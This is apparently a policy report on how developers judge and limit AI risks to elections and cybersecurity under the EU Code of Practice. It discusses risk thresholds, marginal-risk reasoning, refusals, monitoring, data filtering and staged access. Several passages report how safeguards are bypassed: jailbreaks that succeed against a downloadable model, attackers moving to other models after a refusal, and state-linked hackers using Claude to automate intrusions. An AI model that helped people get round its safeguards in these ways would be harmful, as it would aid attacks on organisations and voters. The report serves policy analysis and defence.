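Murray and colleagues haven't tested their method on harmful manipulation, but they believe it would work because manipulation involves an actor, breaks down into steps and causes measurable harm. A covert campaign clearly meets the first two conditions, but the third is doubtful, given the range of 60 to 7,000 votes. They make no such claim for bias, so the method doesn't cover a biased assistant that nobody deliberately slanted.

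### Harms that resist a number

Nobody has a good unit for measuring the loss of trust in genuine recordings, the closure of local newspapers or a narrowing of opinion. If a developer adds up only the harms it can measure, it in effect treats these as zero. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to track important risks even if they can't yet measure them, and includes damage to social trust and democratic processes among the factors to consider. The Code's signatories also recognise the importance of precaution where data are too poor for a complete assessment.

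A developer can track indicators that would change if the harm were growing, such as how often its assistant links to news outlets, how many different parties it recommends to a varied set of fictional voters, and how much its error rate differs between languages. These indicators don't measure the harm itself, but a sharp change in any of them would justify a closer look.

Expert judgement can fill some gaps if the developer collects it carefully. In Murray and colleagues' procedure, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their answers separately, which makes it harder for the most forceful person to decide the outcome. The developer should publish the spread of answers as well as the median. Chen and colleagues' median was 14%,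 but one expert answered 1% and another 60%. Experts can also agree on a wrong answer, and Chen and colleagues cite evidence that experts are overconfident about how persuasive messages are.

When even a range seems too precise, a matrix of broad bands may be the most honest format, provided that the developer defines its terms first. "Unlikely" might mean a 1% to 10% chance at a given national election, and the severity bands might be tens, hundreds, thousands and tens of thousands of votes. The estimate for the covert campaign would then span tens to thousands of votes, so the developer should mark all three bands instead of choosing the middle one. Such a matrix is too coarse for ranking similar risks, because two risks in the same cell can differ almost a hundredfold in expected harm.

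A developer should also write down what would change a rating. The slanted assistant, at an estimated 2,000 votes, is in the thousands band. If monitoring shows that 10% of voters, rather than 4%, ask it about the election, the estimate rises to 5,000 and the rating stays the same. At 20%, the estimate reaches 10,000 and the assistant moves up a band, even though the model hasn't changed.

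## When is a risk acceptable enough to release a model?

The Code of Practice lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, as long as it justifies its criteria to the AI Office and doesn't release a model that fails them. For harmful manipulation, the published criteria are limited. Google DeepMind has a threshold that it calls exploratory, and OpenAI's public summary contains none.

### What the Code requires

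Under Measure 4.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory defines risk tiers for each risk on its list. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, though they may also include the model's tendencies or an estimate of the harm. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached, so that the signatory always has another threshold to watch for.

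Harmful manipulation is one of the four specified risks, so the developer must define a tier for it. As a hypothetical example, a model might reach the tier if a conversation with it moves opinion on policy questions by 15 points on a scale from 0 to 100. For risks outside the four, the developer may use other criteria if tiers don't suit. Political slant is one such risk, because a slanted assistant may be no more capable than a neutral one. The developer could instead require the assistant to recognise each party's supporters about equally often.

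The developer must also leave a safety margin for later improvements in the model, tests that understated its ability and safeguards that people bypass. For example, a model that moves opinion by 12 points in the developer's test would be three points below the invented tier. In the British experiments, two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart, so a later update could raise this model's effect to 15.5 points. A developer that based its margin on that gap would treat the model as having already reached the tier.

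Each risk must be acceptable, and so must the overall risk, but the Code gives no formula for the overall risk. If ten independent risks each have a 1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one does is almost 10%. Risks can also reinforce each other, as when stolen emails make forged ones more believable.

Measure 4.2 allows a developer to proceed with developing, using or releasing a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The developer's report to the AI Office must explain why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. For a slanted assistant, one such condition could be twice as many voters asking it about the election.

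The procedure does not determine whether the right tier is 15 points or 5. Two developers with identical models could both follow it, set different tiers and reach opposite decisions.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Under the current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would reasonably lead to additional severe harm. The definition gives no number for "substantially" and doesn't specify the contexts.

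Google DeepMind tests each new frontier model against an alert threshold, which is meant to be triggered before a model reaches the critical level. If a model triggers it, staff assess how close the model is to the critical level and plan a response, usually more safeguards. Before a model at the critical level can be released externally, it needs internal approval and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of such a model, partly because it expects manipulation to do harm slowly and society to be able to defend itself. That is reasonable for a gradual change in opinion but much less so for a campaign in the last days before a vote.

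A model below the critical level counts as acceptable. For weapons and misalignment, but not for manipulation, Google DeepMind also tracks a lower level, where harm would be significant but not severe. An assistant that shifts each user's vote by half a percentage point would be unlikely to reach a threshold for substantial change, even though it moved more votes than the covert campaign in the estimates above. Google says its other responsibility practices deal with risks outside the framework.

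Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows the test in use. Of 610 British participants, 421 talked with a model that was told to persuade them and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read cards with common arguments. The researchers measured changes in opinion and willingness to donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the cards on most measures, but not significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results were not near the alert threshold. However, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than the older model. Outside testers also sent about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy and found few overtly harmful replies.

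The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro could miss a meaningful difference between the models, because even if 421 people talked with each one, a yes-or-no measure such as signing a petition would reliably detect only a gap of about 10 percentage points or more. The text of the report gives no figure for the alert threshold, so readers can't tell how far below it the model was. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3 raised support for a policy by 14.7 percentage points, which most people would call substantial. Google DeepMind could still be right that severe harm is unlikely, since a campaign would have to reach voters first, but then the decision depends on an assumption about reach that the test didn't examine.

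The cybersecurity part of the same report is easier to check. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which put it over the alert threshold. Google DeepMind then gave it 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks, and it completed none. The company concluded that the model was below the critical level but kept its safeguards in place.

Criteria can change between models, too. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had triggered the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the newer Gemini 3 Pro, assessed under the revised framework, did not. Google DeepMind says the new method is better calibrated to real-world harm, and it again kept its precautions. This may well be correct, but outsiders have little means of checking whether the new threshold is better or just more convenient. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the 2026 update, welcomes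 the changes overall but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement "with limited external accountability".

### How OpenAI dropped persuasion and partly brought it back

In December 2023, OpenAI made persuasion one of four risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework, each rated from low to critical. The April 2025 version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks only three areas and no longer includes persuasion. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for model behaviour), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

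Three months later, the Code required every signatory to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. That risk therefore appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the company's framework under the Code. OpenAI publishes three risk tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. It publishes none for manipulation, calls its approach to that risk exploratory, and says it currently estimates probability and severity only for the other three. If the full framework treats manipulation the same way, it falls short of Measure 4.1. The AI Office receives the full framework unredacted, but the public doesn't.

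OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence against influence operations than testing beforehand. The argument has some merit, since much of what is known about AI-run campaigns comes from such monitoring, and no laboratory test shows how many voters a campaign will reach. But a developer has to decide whether to release a model before this monitoring can begin. If it cites monitoring as a reason the risk is acceptable, it needs evidence of how many campaigns its monitoring misses. Testing beforehand is also possible. Google DeepMind does it, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cybersecurity.

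OpenAI's idea of severe harm also fits elections poorly. Its examples are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. These examples aren't exhaustive, but a campaign that changed the result of an election might cause neither.

The changes since then mostly concern security. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might meet the critical threshold for cybersecurity. In October, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency, and asked its models to help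 users make their own decisions. It acknowledged that current models don't yet fully follow the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A rule about behaviour becomes a criterion for release only if the company measures how often a model breaks it and sets a limit.

Other large developers were slow to set thresholds for manipulation. The frameworks that Amazon and Microsoft published in February 2025 covered weapons, cyberattacks and highly autonomous AI or automated AI research, but not manipulation. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but made no commitments on it because it considered the capability not well enough understood. All of these documents predate the Code. As signatories, these three companies and Mistral must now give the AI Office a framework with a tier for manipulation.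 They have to publish a summary only as far as assessing or reducing the risks requires it.

### The argument from marginal risk

Developers often defend a release by pointing out how little it adds to what people can already do. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. A release decision should depend on the difference between the world with the release and the world without it.
2. People who want to cause the harm can already use other models, or human staff.
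3. Those alternatives work about as well, and will remain available.
4. Withholding the model would therefore prevent little harm.
5. Withholding it would deprive ordinary users of real benefits.
6. The release is therefore acceptable.

Both of the frameworks above let the company consider other developers' models. When a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google DeepMind may consider whether similarly capable models with weaker safeguards are publicly available. If they are, its own release probably adds little risk. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium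 risk".

The third premise fails most often for persuasion. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Grok 4's effect was more than a third smaller than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, so an operator who had to switch from Claude to Grok might lose that much of the effect. The difference is uncertain, but a developer would have to test rival models with equally good instructions before assuming they are equivalent.

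The second premise hardly applies to a slanted assistant, because nobody is looking for a tool to cause the harm. Its users might not get the same slant from another assistant, since the Hungarian tests found two that erred in opposite directions.

### How total risk can rise while everyone stays within the limits

Even if every premise is true for each release, the result can be bad for society. Suppose every developer accepts a new model if it is at most 10% more persuasive than the best one on the market, and the best model today moves opinion by 10 points. After eight releases, each 10% more persuasive than the last, the best model moves opinion by 21.4 points, and no developer has exceeded its limit.

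Risk assessments can also miss the total risk even when no model has become safer. The covert campaign estimated above shifts about 2,670 votes, before subtracting what other tools could have done. If five models would serve the campaign equally well, each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would save no votes. The five marginal risks then add up to zero, even though the campaign still shifts about 2,670 votes. All five developers would have to act together to prevent this.

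Google DeepMind writes that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them, so its own may achieve little if protection elsewhere is weaker. OpenAI's promise to keep its standard above its rival's slows a race to the bottom, but it still lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standard.

A fixed baseline would show the increase. OpenAI already uses one for weapons, where it compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind defines "additional" harm in its misuse thresholds relative to a world without generative AI. It considers rival models later, when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer could likewise measure persuasion against human canvassers or a leaflet and keep using that comparison for years.

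A fixed baseline may lead a developer to withhold a model when doing so protects nobody, because its users would move to a competitor, perhaps one with weaker safeguards. The developer can avoid some of this problem by reporting both the total risk against a fixed baseline and the risk its own release adds. The added risk is relevant to what one company can achieve alone, but only the total shows whether the market as a whole has become more dangerous.

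### The "similarly safe or safer" rule

The Code's exemption from outside evaluation is part of a broader rule in Appendix 2 for comparing models. A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if nothing, including its benchmark scores, suggests that the risk is materially higher than with an older reference model, and if the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen. The developer then also doesn't have to give independent researchers free access to the model after release or publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies for every risk on the developer's list, it can also skip the six-monthly update. In either case, the developer must still decide whether the risks are acceptable.

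The rule limits the upward drift in one respect, by requiring the developer to know the reference model well, including its architecture and safeguards. Normally only the company that built a closed model has that knowledge, so a developer usually can't justify releasing a new model by comparing it to a rival's closed model.

Drift within a single company is harder to rule out. The appendix lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that cause no material increase in risk. Once a new model has gone through the full process and the AI Office has received the report on it, that model can serve as the reference for the next one, so several minor increases could add up. A developer could prevent this by comparing every new model with the original reference as well as the latest.

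Models that were on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can be reference models without having passed an acceptance decision, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think their risks unacceptable. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the more persuasive models in the British experiments, meets the date condition. Benchmarks also don't measure growth in use. An equally slanted successor with ten times as many users may get identical scores while affecting far more people. The developer should treat the growth in users as a reason to believe the risk has increased, though the appendix doesn't mention user numbers.

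### What a developer weighs against the harm

Measure 4.1 doesn't state whether a large benefit can make a larger risk acceptable. In practice, developers take benefits into account. Google DeepMind writes of "balancing safety with innovation" and may accept weaker protection of a model's files if it thinks the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks.

Persuasive ability in a model has substantial benefits, because much of what makes a model persuasive also makes it informative. Conversations with models have raised political knowledge about as much as web searches have, and reduced belief in conspiracy theories. A developer that trained its model to be less convincing might also make it worse at explaining why a rumour is false.

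Restrictions can also have political effects. A ban on using a model for campaigning hardly affects a national party with its own writers, but it may deprive a first-time council candidate of the only help available. An assistant that declines all questions about parties avoids recommending the wrong one, but it also gives no help to voters who have little time to read manifestos. The Charter protects the freedom to receive and impart information, so a developer that blocks lawful political speech to reduce a risk to democracy should count the loss of that speech as a harm too.

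These considerations do not apply when an assistant gives the wrong closing time for polling stations. Nobody benefits from the error, and the assistant can avoid it by sending people to the electoral authority. A developer should therefore ask whether a specific benefit depends on a specific risk, instead of weighing the whole product's usefulness against each fault.

The people who benefit from a model are also partly different from those who bear its risk. If a model affects an election, people who never chose to use it must live with the result too.

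### Who may accept a risk to democracy?

Under the Code, the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, with good reason. It knows its model best, can react to a new finding within hours, and has the legal duty to keep the risks down. People who run safety tests are probably also best placed to make technical judgements, such as how much safety margin a weak test requires. But the company earns money from the release and bears almost none of the damage if the model harms an election. Most leading developers are American, so European voters have no say over the people who decide.

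Unlike a developer, a regulator has no product to sell. The AI Office also receives reports from all signatories, so it can more easily notice when many acceptable risks have added up to an unacceptable one. It could hold all developers to the same limit, so that none could excuse its own risks by pointing to a worse rival. But governments have a stake in political debate, and a ruling party might find an assistant's criticism of its record more dangerous than the opposition would. The danger of political bias is smaller if the regulator limits wrong answers about voting procedures than if it decides how persuasive an argument may be.

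The case for leaving the decision to the public is that the disagreement is largely about values. No experiment can establish whether better access to information justifies a 1% chance of distorting a close election. OpenAI has accepted a similar point about AI that improves itself without human involvement. The company wrote that the decision to go ahead with it must depend partly on "informed democratic choices", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. It would be odd to require less public involvement when the risk is to democracy itself.

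It is much less clear how the public could decide. Companies release models far more often than parliaments pass laws, and a majority might accept a risk that falls mainly on speakers of a small language or supporters of a new party. The Code asks developers to describe whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence a decision to proceed, but a developer can answer that no outsiders do. It also suggests surveys and community consultations as sources of evidence about a model's effects, but these don't give the people consulted a vote on whether to release it.

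A parliament could set limits on the harm, such as the highest tolerable rate of wrong answers about how to vote, and leave developers to measure their models and the AI Office to check the measurements. Politicians could probably agree on that limit, since no party would openly defend giving voters the wrong closing time for polling stations. They would find it much harder to agree on a limit for persuasion, because their own campaigns may want to use models to persuade voters.

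## Which safeguards against misuse still work when attackers can choose another model?

A safeguard against misuse prevents much harm only if the attacker's next-best model is clearly worse. For advanced hacking it still is, because the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four to seven months. But cheap models already write propaganda and try stolen passwords well enough that safeguards on better models prevent little of that harm. When ChatGPT refused to help plan the smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the operators went ahead without it.

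Developers can measure how much abuse a safeguard stops on their own services, but they must also estimate how much of that abuse continues with other models. Criminologists call this shift displacement, as when a burglar who finds one house locked tries the next.

### How a 90% reduction can shrink to 18%

Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a month with one developer's model, and one attempt in ten succeeds. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The developer then introduces safeguards that block 90% of the attempts. Of the 900 blocked attackers, 180 give up and 720 switch, half to rival online services and half to models they download. If those models work equally well, the number of successful attacks is

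(100 + 720) × 10% = 82,

compared with 100 before. The developer's own records show a 90% fall in abuse, but the harm has fallen by only 18%.

The result changes if downloadable models succeed only half as often, or if every online service blocks 90% of attempts. The second case assumes that 80% of the attackers blocked by the rival services switch to downloadable models.

| Successful attacks per month | Downloadable models equally good | Downloadable models half as good |
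|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 100 | 100 |
| One developer blocks 90% | 82 | 64 |
| All online services block 90% | 76 | 45 |

A common standard among online services prevents only 6 more attacks if attackers can download an equally good model, but 19 more if downloadable models lag behind. Agreements between these services are therefore most useful while downloadable models are still behind.

The share of attackers who switch to another model is the hardest of these numbers to obtain, because a developer usually can't see what people do after it turns them away. Threat reports, criminal forums and seized computers can give some idea of where they went.

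### Refusals, monitoring and bans

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests and add filters that check its inputs and outputs. These safeguards vary widely in how well they work. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tried simple ways to bypass the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Depending on the test, 64% to 100% of the attempts worked. None worked against Claude models with their safeguards switched on.

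Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells Claude. A determined attacker would also try more than simple techniques. But other testers have also found weak refusals in downloadable models. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the security firm Irregular gave it, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

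Refusals are much less useful against influence campaigns. A request for a moving speech about pensions looks the same whether it comes from a party's press office or from a contractor running fake accounts. In the persuasion experiments, the major models almost always argued for the side they were assigned. If a model did refuse, the contractor could switch to a weaker one and lose little persuasive effect, since a text the length of a leaflet has much of the effect of a conversation.

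Security requests are similarly ambiguous. A hospital technician and a criminal may both ask whether a flaw lets someone in, so a model that refuses the criminal may also refuse the technician. OpenAI responded in June 2026 by making its specialised security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

Monitoring can resolve some of this ambiguity by examining many requests together. A question about a flaw becomes suspicious when it is asked about thirty unrelated companies. In September 2025, Anthropic found that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of the work in about 30 attacks. China denied involvement. According to Ferra.ru's *Хакеры снова использовали ИИ-модель Claude для атак на компании и правительства* (2025), the hackers stole confidential data from four victims,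 so monitoring did not stop the whole campaign in time.

Unlike a refusal, monitoring gives the developer information that is still useful after attackers switch to another model. The developer can warn the organisations they were targeting and tell other companies how they work. Banning an account stops the developer from learning more about what its owner does. But leaving it open for that reason would mean continuing to help the attacker, so a developer should normally pass on what it knows and close the account.

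Monitoring harms honest users mainly through false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 of a service's million users are abusers, and that monitoring flags 90% of them but also 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 abusers and 9,990 honest users, or about eleven honest users for every abuser. A developer that automatically banned everyone flagged would mostly punish security researchers, novelists and students. Human review before a ban reduces the harm, but it takes time and requires employees to read private conversations.

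Bans are also easy to evade if new accounts are free. Identity checks make accounts harder to replace, but illegal resellers weaken the checks by letting many customers share one approved account. The checks also exclude some legitimate users, such as dissidents who need anonymity and volunteers who maintain free software without an employer to vouch for them. Identity checks are easier to justify for a tool that builds working attacks than for an assistant that explains a party's tax policy.

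### When the model is free to download

An "open-weight" model is one that anyone can download, including its weights, the files containing its learned parameters. People who run a copy on their own computers can change it, and the developer can't see what they do with it, cut off their access or replace their copy with a safer version. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) writes that users who host such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are.

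Companies that rent out computers still have some control over misuse. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, that takes 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Many attackers would therefore have to rent a machine or buy access from a hosting company, which can monitor them even though Moonshot can't. Wealthy attackers can avoid this monitoring, as can those who only need a smaller model.

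The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires safeguards to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, including by retraining the model, and to suit the way the developer releases it. A developer that publishes a model's weights can hardly meet this requirement only by training it to refuse harmful requests. The Code also calls for developers to withdraw or recall a model if necessary, but they cannot recall copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

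Under the Code, a developer need not protect a model against theft if a more capable one is already free to download, since a thief would gain nothing. This is the Code's only allowance for attackers who can switch models. It doesn't extend to safeguards against misuse, so a signatory can't drop them just because a rival's downloadable model has none.

How much these safeguards achieve depends on how far downloadable models lag behind. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. Most of that range is explained by GLM-5.2 doing relatively well on narrow tasks and worse on long attacks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models from January to September 2025.

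Estimates for its successor, GLM-5.3, are similar. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it six to seven months behind closed models, while the US government estimates a gap of about four months.

The gap looks larger on some individual tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports scores of 24% for GLM-5.2 and 32% for Kimi K3. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the leading American models averaged 76%. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

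That was in July. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% in August, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. The best score for a downloadable model had more than doubled in two months. A developer is probably wrong to assume that today's lag will protect the public for a year.

Closed models have also become more capable. In December 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of a well-protected simulated company network in every run it completed. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Nobody was defending the network, and AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. If downloadable models continue to trail closed ones by the same amount of time, criminals could download a model with this ability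 by about the middle of 2027. Until then, attackers have no good substitute for the closed models, so safeguards on those models still prevent attacks.

Safeguards on advanced models would have prevented far fewer of the attacks that British authorities described in November, because finding weak passwords and exposed services doesn't take an advanced model.

### Removing the knowledge before release

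If safeguards added to a finished model stop working once it is published, a developer can try to keep the model from learning the dangerous ability. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. According to The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot kept the general programming material but removed material about hacking from two stages of training: the text the model learned from midway through, and the exercises in which it practised tasks and received rewards for success.

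Moonshot also trained a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts to its hacking skills, so their effect is unusually easy to see. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the share of tasks each model solved in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Downloadable model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
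| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts (unreleased) | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. One likely reason is that K3.1 Pro builds on the same base model as Kimi K3, so filtering the later training stages couldn't remove what the base had already learned. General programming skill also helps with hacking, and Moonshot succeeded in keeping it. The released model scored 65.7% on a programming test, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

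Attackers can switch to DeepSeek's model, which scored higher than Moonshot's released version, so the cuts did not lower the best score available to them. But without the cuts, that score would have risen from 85.7% to 90.5%. This 4.8-point difference is a better measure of what Moonshot prevented than the 9.5-point drop in its own model. The cuts also affect defenders, who may want the same skill to test their own systems.

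Filtering does have an advantage over refusals once the weights are public. Restoring the missing skill requires suitable training material and retraining a very large model, which costs much more than getting round a refusal. Filtering will be difficult to use against manipulation, though, because a model learns to persuade from speeches, newspaper columns and ordinary argument. A developer that removed them all would be left with a poor writing assistant.

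One company's refusals may also weaken other companies' models. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests this could explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so there would have been few such answers to copy. If so, the effect didn't last, because three months later Moonshot's unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks on the company's own test.

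### A head start for defenders

A developer can also give a new model to defenders first. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from sale and started Project Glasswing to let selected organisations use it to look for flaws in important software. Fasano and colleagues count more than 10,000 flaws found before attackers had a comparable model.

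Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than five months later. The Straits Times reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. So the restriction probably gave defenders extra time, but not much. Axios adds that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos. If so, attackers could have found them too, and the defenders' advantage was smaller than one would infer from the 10,000 figure.

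Anthropic made the restriction more permanent with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026 and which share the same underlying model. According to the company's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is generally available, while organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Ordinary users keep a capable assistant, and approved defenders get fewer refusals. The burden falls mostly on applicants, especially small ones that can't easily prove who they are.

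Z.ai tried a shorter version of staged access. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and limited sensitive features to vetted security partners. Two weeks is enough to fix a few urgent flaws, but many organisations take longer to install an update. Once the weights were public, the limits on features worked only if users left them in place.

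Z.ai also argues against restricting access for longer. Baptista and Chen report its view that small security teams and developers of free software need these tools too, and that a handful of companies shouldn't control them. Z.ai's own list of 2,436 flaws in 269 free software projects, described by eWeek, is some evidence that an open model can help defenders. The argument is strongest for organisations that would never get onto a list of trusted partners, and weakest for those with nobody to repair the flaws they find.

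### Will European defenders get access?

Many European organisations could be in that position, partly because Anthropic does not decide alone who gets access. DataFunTalk's *Testing GLM‑5.2* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign citizens, including users abroad and its own foreign employees. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that American officials later allowed the Mythos models to return on a limited basis. A European bank or cybersecurity agency can now apply for Mythos 5.2, but another such order could end its access.

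The Code of Practice does not solve this problem, because it suggests vetted access as a safeguard without requiring the developer to include anyone in the Union. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to study a model's risks, but that doesn't entitle an electricity company to use the model on its own software.

A developer that cites a head start for defenders in its Union-level assessment should therefore state who in the Union has one. If the participants are mainly large American companies, Europe still benefits when they fix software it uses. Software written for a Slovak waterworks or a Portuguese land registry would get no such help. Its operators could search it for vulnerabilities with GLM-5.3 without anyone's permission, but an attacker who had obtained a copy of the software could do the same.

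### What companies and governments can do together

It is easier to stop attackers from switching between online services than from switching to downloaded models. If developers told each other about confirmed abusers, someone banned by one company would have trouble opening an account with another. Developers could share useful information such as payment details, the internet addresses behind an attack and typical patterns of requests. The Code encourages agreements to share information about systemic risks, with protection for sensitive data, but leaves them voluntary.

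Sharing also spreads mistakes. At the false alarm rates above, companies that exchanged every suspicion would lock ten thousand honest people out of several services at once. They should share only cases that a person has confirmed, and give those affected a way to appeal. Data protection law limits what companies can exchange about individuals, but descriptions of attack methods usually contain no personal data. They may also be more useful, since attackers can change accounts more easily than methods.

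The AI Office could help even without such agreements. A signatory must report to the Office within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The Office could remove confidential details and warn the other developers, who might then find the same attackers among their own customers.

A common minimum standard would prevent companies from attracting customers with weaker safeguards. The Code is the closest thing to one in Europe, but Moonshot and DeepSeek, which make two of the most capable downloadable models, haven't signed it. The AI Act also binds non-signatories, so it works better than any voluntary agreement against attackers switching models, as long as it takes effect before the weights are public. After that, a ban in the Union would mainly stop law-abiding companies from using the model.

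The effect of a common standard for downloadable models would depend heavily on its wording. Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The absolute frontier includes closed models, so a developer could follow this rule and still publish something far more dangerous than any earlier downloadable model. The limit would also rise whenever closed models improved. A stricter rule would compare a new model with what people can already download. Based on Moonshot's own test, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have met that rule, but only because DeepSeek's model was already available.

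China's government could do more than the EU to limit the best downloadable models, because most of their developers are in China. In October 2026 it proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates or alters malicious software, and restrictions on tools that find vulnerabilities. If the final rules covered model weights, they could slow the spread of attack tools considerably, but European defenders would also lose tools they can now use without American approval.

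## Which measures can protect public debate across the whole market?

Some measures protect public debate whichever model an attacker uses, because they improve what people see and hear. The easiest to justify is having assistants take their answers about voting procedure from the electoral authority. Labelling AI-generated content makes people slightly less likely to believe a false claim that comes with an AI-made picture, but it does little to weaken a persuasive argument. It also depends on the cooperation of the publisher or the platform, and the people behind a covert campaign won't cooperate.

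### What the law has required since August 2026

Article 50 of the AI Act sets transparency duties for finished AI products, whether or not the model behind them poses a systemic risk. Paul Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains them one by one. Four matter most for public debate:

- A company that offers a chatbot must make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious.
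- A company whose system generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect where it came from.
- A business or public body that publishes a deepfake, meaning realistic AI-made images, audio or video that people could take for real, must label it visibly.
- It must also label AI-written text that it publishes to inform people on matters of public interest, unless a competent person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

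The duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026).

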